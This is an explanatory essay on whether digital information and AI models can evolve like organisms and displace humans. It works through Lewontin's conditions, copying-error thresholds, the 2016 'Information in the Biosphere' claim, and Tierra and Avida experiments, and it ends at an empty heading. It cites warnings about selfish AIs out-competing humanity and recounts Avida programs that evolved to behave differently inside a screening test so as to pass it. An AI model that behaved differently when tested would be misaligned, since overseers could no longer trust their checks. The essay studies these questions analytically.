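# Can digital information and AI evolve like an organism and out-compete humanity?

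## What evolving and competing mean

Evolution by natural selection is change in a population that occurs because some members leave more descendants than others and the descendants resemble them. Charles Darwin described it in 1859 for plants and animals. Digital information, meaning anything a computer stores as a string of symbols, also exists in many copies that differ. A program, a photograph or a joke may circulate in dozens of versions, some of which spread much further than others. Artificial intelligence (AI) models are also files, made up of long lists of numbers that are fixed by training and determine how the model behaves.

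In 2016 three scientists argued that digital information copies, varies and recombines much as genes do, and that it might one day compete with biological life. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have since made, tested and disputed the same claim about AI. In one of the starkest versions, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety warned that natural selection among AIs may lead to selfish traits, and that AIs' advantages over people could eventually let them displace humanity.

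That warning combines a claim about evolution with a claim about harm, and either could be true without the other. Wheat, for example, has evolved in farmers' fields for thousands of years and is a useful food. A badly designed machine could do great damage without reproducing.

### The conditions for natural selection

Most discussions start from a short list drawn up by an American geneticist. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, and a population evolves by natural selection while they hold:

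1. Its members differ from one another in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Offspring resemble their parents (inheritance).
3. Different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction).

The last condition depends on fitness, the average number of copies that one copy leaves, counting only copies that can themselves produce copies. Fitness doesn't measure strength or quality, so a dull joke that people forward has higher fitness than a good one they keep to themselves.

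Nothing in the list refers to DNA, cells or life. Lewontin stressed that the population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of genes, other material in the cell or culture. One of his examples is a test-tube experiment in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying mistakes produced mutants, and under some conditions a mutant was copied faster than the original and took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the original strand took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant 2.0. At those rates, the original would grow about a thousandfold in 41 minutes and the mutant about 1.5 millionfold, if the raw materials lasted. Without the chemical, both took 1.0 minute to double,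 so the mutant's advantage depended on its surroundings, as fitness always does.

Lewontin's 1970 wording of the conditions required fitness itself to pass from parent to offspring. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith showed in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that a heritable trait is enough. If tall parents have more children in one generation and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height has no effect on fertility from then on. Parent and offspring only have to be more alike than two individuals picked at random from different generations. Death alone is not enough. A disease that kills one type faster than another changes the mix, but the survivors still have to reproduce. Likewise, deleting the least popular files on a server reduces the population but does not make it evolve.

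Godfrey-Smith also considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant. A breeder's kennel meets the three conditions as well as a wild wolf pack does. But the distinction matters to anyone worried about losing control, because people decide which copies reproduce in controlled breeding, whereas in uncontrolled selection copies spread by their own success. Many real populations fall in between, just as a population can meet the three conditions to different degrees.

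### Replicators, organisms, populations and things that only change

Popular accounts of digital evolution often confuse replicators, organisms, populations that evolve, and systems that merely grow or change.

The biologist Richard Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). Read loosely, this definition covers almost everything. *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) notes that human thumbs would qualify if resemblance through some causal chain were enough. Dawkins's narrower category, the active replicator, is more useful. It is a thing that multiplies by copying and whose features affect how many copies appear. A catchy tune is an active replicator because people repeat it for being catchy, whereas the hiss on an old recording is copied along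 with the tune but doesn't help it spread.

A replicator does not have to copy itself. Lewontin complained in later work that genes cannot make themselves, and that a complex machinery of proteins makes them, using existing genes as models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this machinery to a photocopier, which does all the copying while its users care only about the text on the page. Requiring replicators to copy themselves would exclude genes as well as computer files, which people sometimes say cannot be replicators because they sit idle until a computer copies them.

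*Philosophy of Biology* (Godfrey-Smith, 2014) starts from the intuitive view that living things maintain their organization, develop and reproduce. Dawkins denied that organisms are replicators, because sexual reproduction breaks up each body's combination of genes and most changes that a body undergoes in its lifetime do not reach its offspring. The philosopher David Hull called organisms interactors, meaning things that interact with their environment as cohesive wholes and thereby cause some replicators to multiply more than others. For example, when a population of moths becomes darker in a sooty area, the genes are the replicators and the moths are the interactors.

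An evolutionary individual is a unit that reproduces as a whole and on which selection acts as a whole, such as a cell or an animal. Functioning as a unit is usually thought not to be enough to make something an evolutionary individual. An animal and the microbes it carries function together, but most philosophers deny that they form one evolutionary individual. *Are physiological individuals evolutionary individuals* disputes this view. Whether software is alive tells us very little about whether it can evolve, since RNA in a test tube evolves without being an organism.

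A Darwinian population evolves through changes in the proportions of its types, and no single member needs to change. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, contrast this with the universe of stars, which changes because every star goes through its own stages and finally burns out.

By that standard, much digital change is not Darwinian evolution. The world's stored data could double without evolving if people wrote each file once and nothing about a file affected whether anyone copied it. A single AI model that its developer keeps retraining also changes more like a star than a species. The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, places today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, broadly in this category, which he calls "persistence without descent". They accumulate improvements from one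 update to the next but do not reproduce independently.

### How a small advantage spreads

Suppose one member in a million belongs to a new type, and the new type leaves 10% more offspring per generation than the old. The easiest quantity to follow is the odds, meaning the number of new-type members divided by the number of old. If each old-type member leaves *w* offspring, each new-type member leaves 1.1*w*. The *w* cancels, so the odds multiply by 1.1 every generation, whether the population as a whole is growing, steady or shrinking. After *n* generations they stand at

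1.1^*n* / 1,000,000

and the two types are level when 1.1^*n* equals one million. That gives *n* = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.1) = 13.82 / 0.0953, or about 145 generations.

The new type stays rare for most of that time, taking about 97 generations to reach 1% of the population. It then takes 48 more to reach half and another 48 to reach 99%. This S-shaped path is called the logistic curve, and *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (Wilke, 2005) derives it for any favoured type when copying makes no errors. The time depends much more on the size of the advantage than on how rare the type is at first. A type with a 1% advantage would need about 1,390 generations to reach half the population, and one that leaves twice as many offspring would need 20. Lewontin gives a natural case near the fast end. In evening primroses, pollen with one version of a gene has an advantage of 2.7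 to 1 over pollen with the other, so the losing version would fall tenfold in 2.3 generations if nothing opposed the trend.

The arithmetic leaves out luck. While the new type has only a handful of members, an accident can wipe it out despite its advantage.

It also counts generations without regard to how long they take. Godfrey-Smith describes two types that each split in two, one faster than the other. If one splits daily and the other every second day, they are equally fit by a simple count of offspring, but after ten days a single member of the fast type has 1,024 descendants and a single member of the slow type has 32. This matters when comparing people with software. At 25 years a generation, 145 human generations take about 3,600 years. A program that copied itself once a minute would go through 145 generations in under two and a half hours.

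### Too many errors, and too few

Inheritance depends on accurate copying, and a short formula gives the limit. If a copying process gets each symbol wrong with probability *u*, independently of the others, then it copies a sequence of *L* symbols intact with probability

(1 − *u*)^*L*.

If copying introduces an average of one error per thousand symbols, a sequence of 1,000 symbols is copied without error 37% of the time, and a sequence of 10,000 symbols about once in 22,000 attempts.

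The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how copying errors affect selection. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) expresses the result as a replacement rate, which is a type's fitness multiplied by the fraction of its offspring that carry no error. Suppose the type with the 10% advantage is 1,000 symbols long, and any miscopied version drops back to the ordinary fitness of 1. At one error per 20,000 symbols, 95% of its copies are intact, and its replacement rate is 1.1 × 0.951, or 1.046. It spreads but levels off at about 46% of the population, because its own faulty copies keep replenishing the rest. At one error per 10,000 symbols, the replacement rate falls to 0.995, and the type gradually disappears even though it is still the fittest in the population.

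Eigen called this limit the error threshold. For a given advantage, doubling the error rate roughly halves the longest sequence that selection can maintain. Simulations of the AIDS virus in *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold* showed nearly that relation. Real genomes also seem to fit it, since their length is about the inverse of the error rate per symbol, according to *Hypercycle*. Crossing the threshold means losing the best type, but Bull and colleagues point out that the population dies out only if no type can replace itself. A sharp threshold is also partly a product of the model. Wilke cites a proof that it exists only where no error is fatal. In real genomes and computer programs, many errors make little or no difference, but some are fatal.

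Perfect copying also stops evolution. Selection can still act on the types that already exist, but only until the fittest is the only one left. Computers check their copies and make very few errors, so random miscopying is a poor source of variation for most digital things. New versions have to come from elsewhere, such as a person editing a file, a program that rewrites code or a developer who trains a model further. Godfrey-Smith argues that Darwinian evolution can still work on variation that someone or something has steered, although selection then explains less of the outcome.

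### Competition, parasitism and mutualism

Natural selection can occur without one group harming another. Lewontin illustrates this with two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. The strain that divides faster comes to dominate the flask, but the slower strain keeps growing too, though its share falls. The claim that AI could out-compete humanity therefore goes further than the claim that AI could evolve or even outnumber people. It requires that the presence of one side leave the other worse off.

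Ecologists classify relations between two parties by these effects, comparing how each party does with how it would do if the other were absent. In competition both sides lose. Two trees that shade each other both grow less than they would alone, even if one ends up much taller. In parasitism one side gains and the other loses. A virus reproduces by using the copying machinery of the cell it infects, and Godfrey-Smith remarks that parasitism is possible wherever reproductive machinery exists. In mutualism both sides gain. Lewontin describes a fungus in which two kinds of nucleus share the same cell fluid. Each has a different defect that stops it from making adenine, which it needs to copy itself, and each supplies the enzyme that the other lacks. Neither could multiply alone without an outside source of adenine.

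A gene or a file gains when its fitness rises and loses when its fitness falls. Fitness is too narrow a measure for people, who can lose money, time, health or a say in decisions and still have just as many children. A digital thing could therefore be a parasite on human attention without measurably affecting the size of the human population.

A parasite can also arise from its own host. Rainey gives the example of transmissible cancers, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils. These began as an animal's own cells, escaped the body's controls, and now spread between animals as separate lineages that mutate and evolve. He uses them to show that something a lineage makes can become an independent evolving population at that lineage's expense. They are a precedent, but we can't infer from them how likely software is to do the same.

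### When units join

A major transition in evolution is a rare change in how life stores and passes on information, often with smaller units joining into a larger one. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry counted humans among the products of such a transition. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes a stricter kind, the transition in individuality, which also produces a new evolutionary individual. Genes joined into chromosomes; two free-living microbes merged into the complex cell from which animals and plants descend; single cells formed many-celled bodies; and some insects formed colonies that reproduce as colonies. In each case the parts came to reproduce as one, though seldom perfectly, since a body's cells can still multiply on their own as cancer. Rainey finds it hard, though not impossible, to argue that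 human societies have already met this stricter standard. Close dependence between two parties is not enough, because the tests for a new individual depend on whether the pair reproduces as one.

### Four questions for any candidate

The candidates for an evolving digital thing range from stored files and computer viruses to AI models and pairs of a person and an AI. The same questions apply to all of them:

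- What does the process copy: a file, a program, an idea, a set of numbers, or a whole partnership?
- What varies among the copies, and which of those differences carry over to the copies made from them?
- What decides which copies spread? It may be a person choosing, the copies' own features in an environment nobody controls, or some mixture.
- What do people lose by it, compared with how they would fare if the thing did not exist?

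## The 2016 claim that digital information is a new living replicator

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) argued in *Information in the Biosphere* that digital information is a new kind of replicator whose arrival may change life as much as DNA's did. Michael Gillings and Darrell Kemp are biologists at Macquarie University in Sydney, and Martin Hilbert studies communication at the University of California, Davis. They published the argument in the biology journal *Trends in Ecology & Evolution* and a popular version in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers.

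Gillings and colleagues start from the major transitions in evolution, such as the shift from RNA to DNA and, much later, the rise of language and culture. Each new way of storing information depended on the older ones. They think digital code comes next, and they stress how fast it has arrived, estimating that the digital share of information stored with technology rose from less than 1% in the mid-1980s to more than 99% about thirty years later.

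They compare the four carriers of information in a table, whose values they call indicative:

| | RNA | DNA | Culture | Binary code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Before 3.8 billion years ago | 3.8 billion years ago to now | 100,000 years ago to now | Now onwards |
| Unit of copying | RNA letters | DNA letters | Speech sounds and written characters | Bit (a 0 or a 1) |
| Errors per symbol copied | 10^-4 to 10^-6 | 10^-8 to 10^-10 | Many in speech, fewer in hand copying, fewest in print | About 10^-6 to 10^-17 |
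| Maximum size | 1,700 to 30,000 letters (RNA viruses) | 1 million to 100 billion letter pairs (cellular life) | 1 to 100 million words (sentence to encyclopedia) | Far more than 8 × 10^24 bits |
| Expression | RNA enzymes, early cells | Bodies of organisms | Human minds | Natural and artificial intelligence |

The sizes are for different kinds of things. For RNA, DNA and culture, the authors give the length of one genome or one text, but for binary code they give the capacity of a giant storage facility, which would hold many separate files. They then develop the comparison under five headings: storage, replication, expression, selection and variation.

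### Storage

A byte can encode four pairs of DNA letters. Gillings and colleagues estimate that the world stored about 5 × 10^21 bytes of digital data in 2014. The genomes of all 7.2 billion people then alive would have filled about 10^19 bytes, so digital storage held about 500 times as much. The DNA in all the cells on Earth comes to 1.325 × 10^37 bytes. They say digital storage will rival that amount in about 110 years if it keeps growing at 30–38% a year.

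To catch up, the stored bytes have to grow by a factor of 2.65 × 10^15. At a yearly growth rate *g*, that takes

ln(2.65 × 10^15) / ln(1 + *g*) = 35.5 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

Annual growth of 38% gives 110 years, and 30% gives 135 years. The authors also write that storage had been doubling about every 2.5 years, which is 32% a year and gives 128 years. Their headline figure of 110 years therefore assumes the fastest growth rate in their range. In The Conversation, they shortened it to 100 years and wrote that the internet's storage capacity was already "approaching" 10^24 bytes. That is 200 times their journal article's figure for all digital storage in 2014.

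The DNA total comes from *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015). They multiplied estimated numbers of cells by average genome sizes, with a margin of error of about two-thirds of the total in either direction. At 38% growth, that error only moves the date when digital information would match the total to between 107 and 112 years away, and the growth rate affects the date far more.

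Growth seems to have been slower since. The market research firm IDC (2020) estimated that stored data was doubling about every four years, which is 19% a year. IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* put the world's installed storage capacity at 6.7 zettabytes in 2020 and forecast growth of 19.2% a year to 2025. IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026* gave a figure of 7.9 zettabytes for 2021. IDC and Hilbert use different methods, so the small rise from 5 zettabytes in 2014 to 6.7 in 2020 probably reflects the difference in methods as well as actual growth. But IDC's own figures point to growth of slightly under 20% a year, and at 19.2% storage would need about 200 years from 2020 to match the DNA total.

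More recent evidence is mixed. IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025) described the expansion of storage as marked by "uncertainty and restraint". Gartner expects capacity in data centres to grow by 19.5% a year between 2024 and 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *High-capacity HDD roadmap* (2026). Demand from AI has since pushed some figures up. Tom's Hardware's *Tape companies ship 160 exabytes of storage in 2025* reports that makers of storage tape shipped 57% more capacity in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Revenue from external storage systems for businesses rose 22.7% over the same period, according to IT-Online's *Enterprise storage shakes off its slump* (2026), though higher prices account for part of that and IDC expected shortages to hold back volume.

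Any such projection also depends on storage devices getting denser for a century or more. The largest hard drives shipping in 2026 hold 44 terabytes. Storing as much information as all the DNA on Earth would take 3 × 10^23 of them, and at roughly 700 grams each they would weigh almost three times as much as the Moon. Landenmark and colleagues estimate that the DNA weighs about 50 billion tonnes.

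It is also unclear what to count, since the DNA total includes every copy in every cell. One person's genome fills about 1.5 gigabytes, but an adult's body contains trillions of copies of it. Mother Jones (2011) quoted a study in which Hilbert and Priscila López put the DNA of one adult at about 10^23 bits and everything on the world's devices in 2007 at 2.4 × 10^21, about a fortieth as much. Gillings and colleagues cite the same study when they state that digital storage vastly exceeds the DNA of a human adult. Their statement is true if only one copy of the genome is counted, but not if all the DNA in the body is, even by their own figure for 2014.

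If each species is instead counted once, ten million species, each with a genome as long as the average plant's 6 billion letter pairs, would need 1.5 × 10^16 bytes. The world's devices in 2014 could have held that 300,000 times over. So digital storage overtook life long ago by this count, but will do so only in a century or two if every copy counts. Landenmark and colleagues defend counting every copy, because even identical organisms interact with different surroundings and a species with too few members dies out. That seems reasonable for their purpose of estimating how much information the biosphere holds and processes. They also say that their approach does not necessarily imply a planet-wide superorganism.

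Neither way of counting measures fitness. Hilbert's method multiplies the number of storage devices by the capacity of each (Hilbert 2017, *Information Quantity*), so his totals include empty space. IDC expected about two-thirds of installed capacity to be in use in 2024. Buying more disks raises the world total without giving any file an advantage, and a backup program that copies every file each night copies useless files as often as useful ones.

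Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, compared how much information living things and technology transmit, rather than how much they store. For the biosphere, they counted only bacteria and similar single cells living in biofilms, the dense layers in which many microbes grow. They multiplied 7 × 10^29 cells by six neighbours each, by the 0.4% of cells they assumed were signalling at any moment, and by 10^-4 bits per second for each pair, which gave about 1.7 × 10^24 bits per second. For technology, they used internet traffic, which was 3.8 × 10^14 bits per second in 2017. By 2022 it was still about a billion times smaller than their figure for the biosphere. If traffic kept growing by 26% a year, it would overtake the biosphere around 2113.

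Lingam and colleagues remark that this is close to the date in the 2016 paper. The agreement supports that date less than it seems to, because the two calculations start from different gaps and use different growth rates. If stored bytes grew 26% a year, they would need 154 years to match DNA. Lingam and colleagues also warn that the share of cells signalling and the rate per pair are poorly known, and that steady exponential growth may not last. If their rate for the biosphere were a hundred times too high or too low, the crossing would move by about 20 years. In any case, neither chemical signalling between neighbouring bacteria nor most internet traffic is inheritance.

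### Replication

The paper's argument about copying is stronger. Spoken words change as people repeat them, and scribes and then printers reduced these changes, much as DNA improved on the accuracy of RNA. Digital copying can be more accurate still. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a sender can make the error rate as low as desired by adding redundant symbols that let the receiver detect and repair errors, provided the transmission rate is below the channel's capacity. Gillings and colleagues conclude that digital information can, in principle, copy itself forever with little or no loss.

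Their figures for digital error rates are less convincing. The worst rate in their table, about one in a million, is no better than RNA's. They support the best rates by saying that a commercial laptop is accurate to 15–17 decimal digits. That appears to be the precision with which computers ordinarily store numbers during arithmetic, which has little to do with how often they miscopy files. Still, computers do copy files very accurately.

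At the best digital rate in the table, one error in 10^17 bits, selection could preserve a sequence of up to about 12,500 terabytes without crossing the error threshold. But few errors also mean few new variants. About one in 12.5 million copies of a one-gigabyte video would contain a wrong bit, while a bacterium with 5 million letter pairs, copying at the best DNA rate in the table, makes an error in about one copy in 2,000.

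Gillings and colleagues suggest that faster reproduction may make up the difference. The fastest bacterium they mention doubles in about 10 minutes, so a line of its descendants would pick up one error in roughly two weeks. For the video to pick up errors as quickly, somebody would have to copy it about ten times a second, always from the latest copy. But most viewers receive a video from the publisher's servers, so a billion viewers may have a billion copies of the same master file. Each copy is only one generation removed from the original, so errors can't build up.

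### Expression

DNA affects the world through the bodies that cells build with it, and digital information does so through what software does. Gillings and colleagues mention programs that set prices, choose what people see on the web, organize employees' work and provide psychotherapy. They see AI as a powerful way for digital information to affect the world, and note that programs given only the pixels of a game's screen and a score had learned to outplay human experts within hours.

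The effects of software matter to its evolution only if they change how many copies of it people or machines make. A bird's beak helps the bird to feed, survive and pass on the genes that shaped the beak. The code in a heart pacemaker keeps a patient alive, but the code spreads when the manufacturer sells more pacemakers. Better code may lead to more sales, but this depends on engineers, regulators and doctors, any of whom can break the connection. The connection is much more direct for a social media post, whose words make readers want to share it.

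### Selection

Most of the paper's examples come from social media and the web. At the time, people sent about 500 million tweets a day, of which a few spread while many remained single copies. YouTube served more than 5 billion videos a day. Gillings and colleagues write that each download of a video or an email file replicates it and makes it more abundant.

That is too generous if fitness counts only copies that can themselves be copied, because most digital copies leave no further copies. Someone who streams a video usually receives temporary data that the device soon overwrites. According to IDC, people and machines created or replicated 64.2 zettabytes of data in 2020 and kept less than 2% of it into 2021.

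The remaining copies differ in how well they spread, because people and programs choose among them. These choices don't rule out evolution, but they affect what the evidence shows. If a company copies a spreadsheet to 50 offices because its accountants need the figures, their needs explain the copying. A file resembles a gene that spreads by its effects only when something about the file itself regularly attracts more copying, as with a joke or a shocking headline. Claims about such memes (ideas that spread from person to person) need separate evidence.

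Selection also has to favor the same traits for some time to produce adaptations. Even a 10% advantage has to last for many generations before a rare type becomes common. Gillings and colleagues observe that digital code can reach billions of devices within hours and be forgotten days later. Such brief popularity gives selection little time to act, unless the same underlying feature, such as outrage, makes one post after another popular.

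Gillings and colleagues concede that digital replicators do not compete for resources in quite the same way as living organisms do. "They simply compete for reproduction," they write. When two posts compete for the same reader, one post wins at the other's expense. This difference deserves more attention than they give it, because out-competing people would mean taking something that people also need. They mention the growing electricity use of data centres as a limit on digital growth, but they don't argue that data centres deprive living things of energy.

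### Variation

New versions of digital things come mostly from deliberate changes. When Gillings and colleagues wrote, Wikipedia had received more than 750 million edits, most of them directed rather than random. They call this selection more Lamarckian than neo-Darwinian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that parents pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. Similarly, a correction to an encyclopedia article appears in every later copy. In the neo-Darwinian account, a blacksmith's children do not inherit his muscles. Mutations arise without regard to what would help the organism, and selection determines which ones spread.

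This accurately describes editing, and it weakens the analogy with living things, because the skill comes largely from the editors and selection explains less. Editors also have goals for the result, and can throw away a version that spreads well but contains false statements.

The authors make a stronger point about recombination. Living things mostly combine genes with close relatives, but a person or program can, in principle, combine any digital information with any other. In 2015 a standard smartphone could store about twice as much information as the largest known animal genome, and the authors expected the whole digital world to hold about 10^13 times more than that genome. They describe data mining as a directed form of recombination and mention programs that composed music in the style of Mozart.

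A large number of possible combinations does not imply a large number of useful ones. Splicing the bytes of a photograph into a spreadsheet usually produces a broken file. Sexual reproduction works because the two parents' chromosomes line up, so that one version of a gene replaces another. Digital recombination needs something that understands both sources well enough to join them, which the 2016 paper acknowledges when it describes efforts to put data into formats that machines can interpret. Large language models have since made it much easier to combine text from many sources. That increases variation, but the text still depends on someone or something to copy it.

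### Whether the internet is an organism

Gillings and colleagues suggest that digital technology is on some levels an organism. They cite the economist W. Brian Arthur, who wrote that technology as a whole is a living organism, since it uses energy, adapts, and produces new technology from its own parts. They answer the objection that digital systems cannot reproduce without energy and instructions by saying that an animal without food or with a damaged reproductive system cannot reproduce either. They add that people can now give an artificial system "the will to survive, reproduce, and to strive for increasing fitness", but they offer no example or reference to support this.

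The article in The Conversation put the suggestion more strongly: "We need to start thinking about the internet as an organism that can evolve." This confuses the network with the things on it. The internet is a single system that has grown and changed enormously, as a star does, but it has no offspring, so there is no population for selection to act on.

The comparison is much stronger if the internet is treated as a habitat, and posts, programs and AI models as the populations living in it. Each kind of inhabitant then needs separate evidence, because the growth of a habitat doesn't show which of its inhabitants evolve. The comparison between a hungry animal and an unplugged computer is also weak, because a well-fed animal reproduces using machinery that its own body has built, while an ordinary file on a computer with plenty of power stays where it is until someone copies it.

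### Competition, cooperation and dependence

Gillings and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. Biological and digital information might reach a point where they compete through natural selection, or they might fuse into a superorganism in which people and machines divide the work of processing information with little conflict. The researchers don't say in the journal article which is more likely. In their popular article, they write that, to biologists, it sounds as if the digital world might be able to out-compete us.

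Their evidence for the darker outcome is the history of earlier transitions, which they say "essentially resulted in the enslavement of the old information carriers". RNA became a messenger for DNA. Bacteria that entered larger cells became mitochondria, which supply those cells with energy. Most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants of their own and exist to support the few that do. In a statement from Macquarie University, Gillings said that evolutionary advances often drive earlier species extinct and that people should work to avoid that fate with technology.

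The history is less one-sided. RNA viruses, which still keep their genes in RNA, appear in the 2016 paper's table. Bacteria and similar cells remain the most numerous living things by far, and they hold about 30% of the world's DNA by Landenmark and colleagues' estimate. Even the bacteria that became mitochondria did well if success means number of copies, since they now live inside the cells of almost every animal and plant, but they lost their independence. People could also lose their independence without any fall in population, so the example is a better warning about control than about extinction.

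A handful of past transitions is also a poor guide to the odds of the next. In those cases, both parties already reproduced and evolved. The pattern can't be applied to digital information without evidence that it does so too, and most of the evidence for the 2016 claim concerns quantity and speed.

The warning about dependence doesn't require the internet to be alive or to hold more information than DNA. Gillings and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that pacemakers communicated wirelessly, algorithms executed most stock trades, AI ran electricity grids, and one in three American marriages began online. Dependence is not harmful in itself, but it makes a service harder to leave, so people may put up with a good deal of bad treatment before they do.

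The authors also warn that any symbiosis, or close association between different organisms, can turn parasitic, which they describe as one organism faring much better than the other. An unequal benefit isn't enough for parasitism, since the partner that gains less may still be better off than it would be alone. With that correction the warning is sound, and people can test it without settling whether digital technology is an organism. For a particular program, post or AI model, they can ask whether its users would be better off without it and whether the features that harm them also help it spread. If both answers are yes, it succeeds at their expense. If it harms them but the harmful features don't help it spread, the cause may simply be bad design, which its makers can fix without losing users.

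## Programs that copy themselves inside sealed computers

Laboratory experiments showed more than thirty years ago that software can evolve by natural selection, though the 2016 paper raised a broader question. Several groups have since run simulated computers in which short programs copy themselves imperfectly, pass on the errors and compete for space.

### Tierra and its parasites

The best-known early system is Tierra, which Thomas Ray, a biologist then at the University of Delaware, described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Ray wanted to create life in a computer rather than simulate it. Tierra is a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer. Its memory, which Ray called the soup, held 60,000 instructions of 32 kinds. Each program in the soup had its own simulated processor, and the real computer ran a short slice of each program in turn.

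Ray wrote one program to start the process. This ancestor was 80 instructions long and copied itself as follows:

1. It searched memory for two marker patterns, one at its own beginning and one at its end, and subtracted their addresses to get its length.
2. It reserved an empty block of memory of that length.
3. It ran a loop that copied one instruction at a time into the new block.
4. It executed a "divide" instruction, which gave the copy its own processor and ended the parent's right to write to it.
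5. It returned to step 2 and made another copy.

Tierra was designed to introduce errors. It flipped a random bit somewhere in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions that ran, and a bit in one of every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied. At those rates, 3% to 8% of the ancestor's copies contained a copying error. Instructions also occasionally ran incorrectly, for example by adding two instead of one.

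When about 375 programs had filled 80% of the soup, a routine that Ray called the reaper began removing them. New programs joined the bottom of a queue, and the reaper removed whichever program was at the top. Programs that generated errors moved up the queue, so faulty ones tended to be removed early and sound ones were mostly removed because of age. Because space was now limited, programs that copied themselves faster displaced the others.

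Within the first few million instructions, programs appeared that could not copy themselves. Ray worked out that a single flipped bit could produce one by changing the marker at the start of the ancestor's copying code from 1100 to 1110, which was also the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lacked the copying code.

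The 45-instruction program could not reproduce on its own. Tierra stopped programs from writing in one another's memory, but let them read and run the code there. When the short program called a copying routine it didn't have, the search for one continued into neighbouring memory, usually for up to 200 to 400 instructions. If the search reached a complete program, the short program used that program's copying routine to copy itself.

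Ray noted that the parasites did their hosts no direct harm, since the hosts went on running. The relationship was still parasitic in the ecological sense, because when the soup was full, every space a parasite occupied was lost to the hosts. When hosts became scarce, the parasites' searches failed, the resulting errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, as predators and prey do.

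Some programs with 79 instructions later resisted the parasites, until a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could live among them. Ray called another group of programs hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code never handed control back. It loaded the hyper-parasite's address and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on made copies of the hyper-parasite. After the hyper-parasites had driven the parasites extinct, 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Then 27-instruction programs evolved that sat between them and captured control as it passed.

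Ray designed none of these relations, but his decision to leave memory readable made them possible. Parasites also preserved variety. With mutation switched off, Ray started a soup with 20 sizes of self-copying program, and only the eight smallest were left after 30 million instructions. When he added a parasite and repeated the run, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after 35 million instructions.

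### Building a complex function

Tierra's programs mostly became shorter or better at exploiting one another. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) asked in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* whether random errors and selection could also build something complicated. They used Avida, a similar system in which programs get extra processing time for performing logical operations on 32-bit strings.

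Each population had 3,600 programs, all descended from a 50-instruction ancestor that could copy itself but could not perform any logical operations. Copying introduced about one mutation for every four or five copies of the ancestor. The researchers rewarded nine logical operations with extra speed. The easiest doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, called EQU (for "equals"), multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logical instruction available was NAND, and performing EQU takes at least five NANDs combined correctly. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

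| Operations that earned processing time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler ones (36 versions) | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they produced more variants, an average of about 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million in the first row. The complicated operation evolved only when simpler ones were also rewarded, but no particular simpler operation was essential.

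In one population the researchers traced every ancestor of the winning program. EQU, the line's most valuable ability, appeared at the 111th mutated generation and depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions. The mutation just before it had cut fitness by more than half, but it was necessary for EQU, which stopped working when the researchers reversed that mutation.

This is cumulative adaptation, and nobody chose which individual programs reproduced. But the researchers decided which abilities earned a program processing time, and how much. Avida therefore falls between controlled breeding and uncontrolled selection.

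### Evading a test

A researcher's control over such a system can also fail. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from people who run evolution in software, includes an example from Charles Ofria, one of the Avida researchers. Ofria was studying how programs evolve to withstand frequent mutation, and he wanted to stop them from getting faster at copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

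Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. These programs passed the test because they appeared not to reproduce, but they copied quickly in the main population.

He then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, which helped but did not solve the problem. Some programs evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could copy faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

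The test deleted fast copiers that behaved the same way inside and outside the test, and kept those whose code happened to respond to the difference. Programs could therefore pass without any notion of being tested. The account doesn't include figures for how often this happened, so it is evidence that selection can defeat a screening test, but not of how often it does.

### Copying that starts from random code

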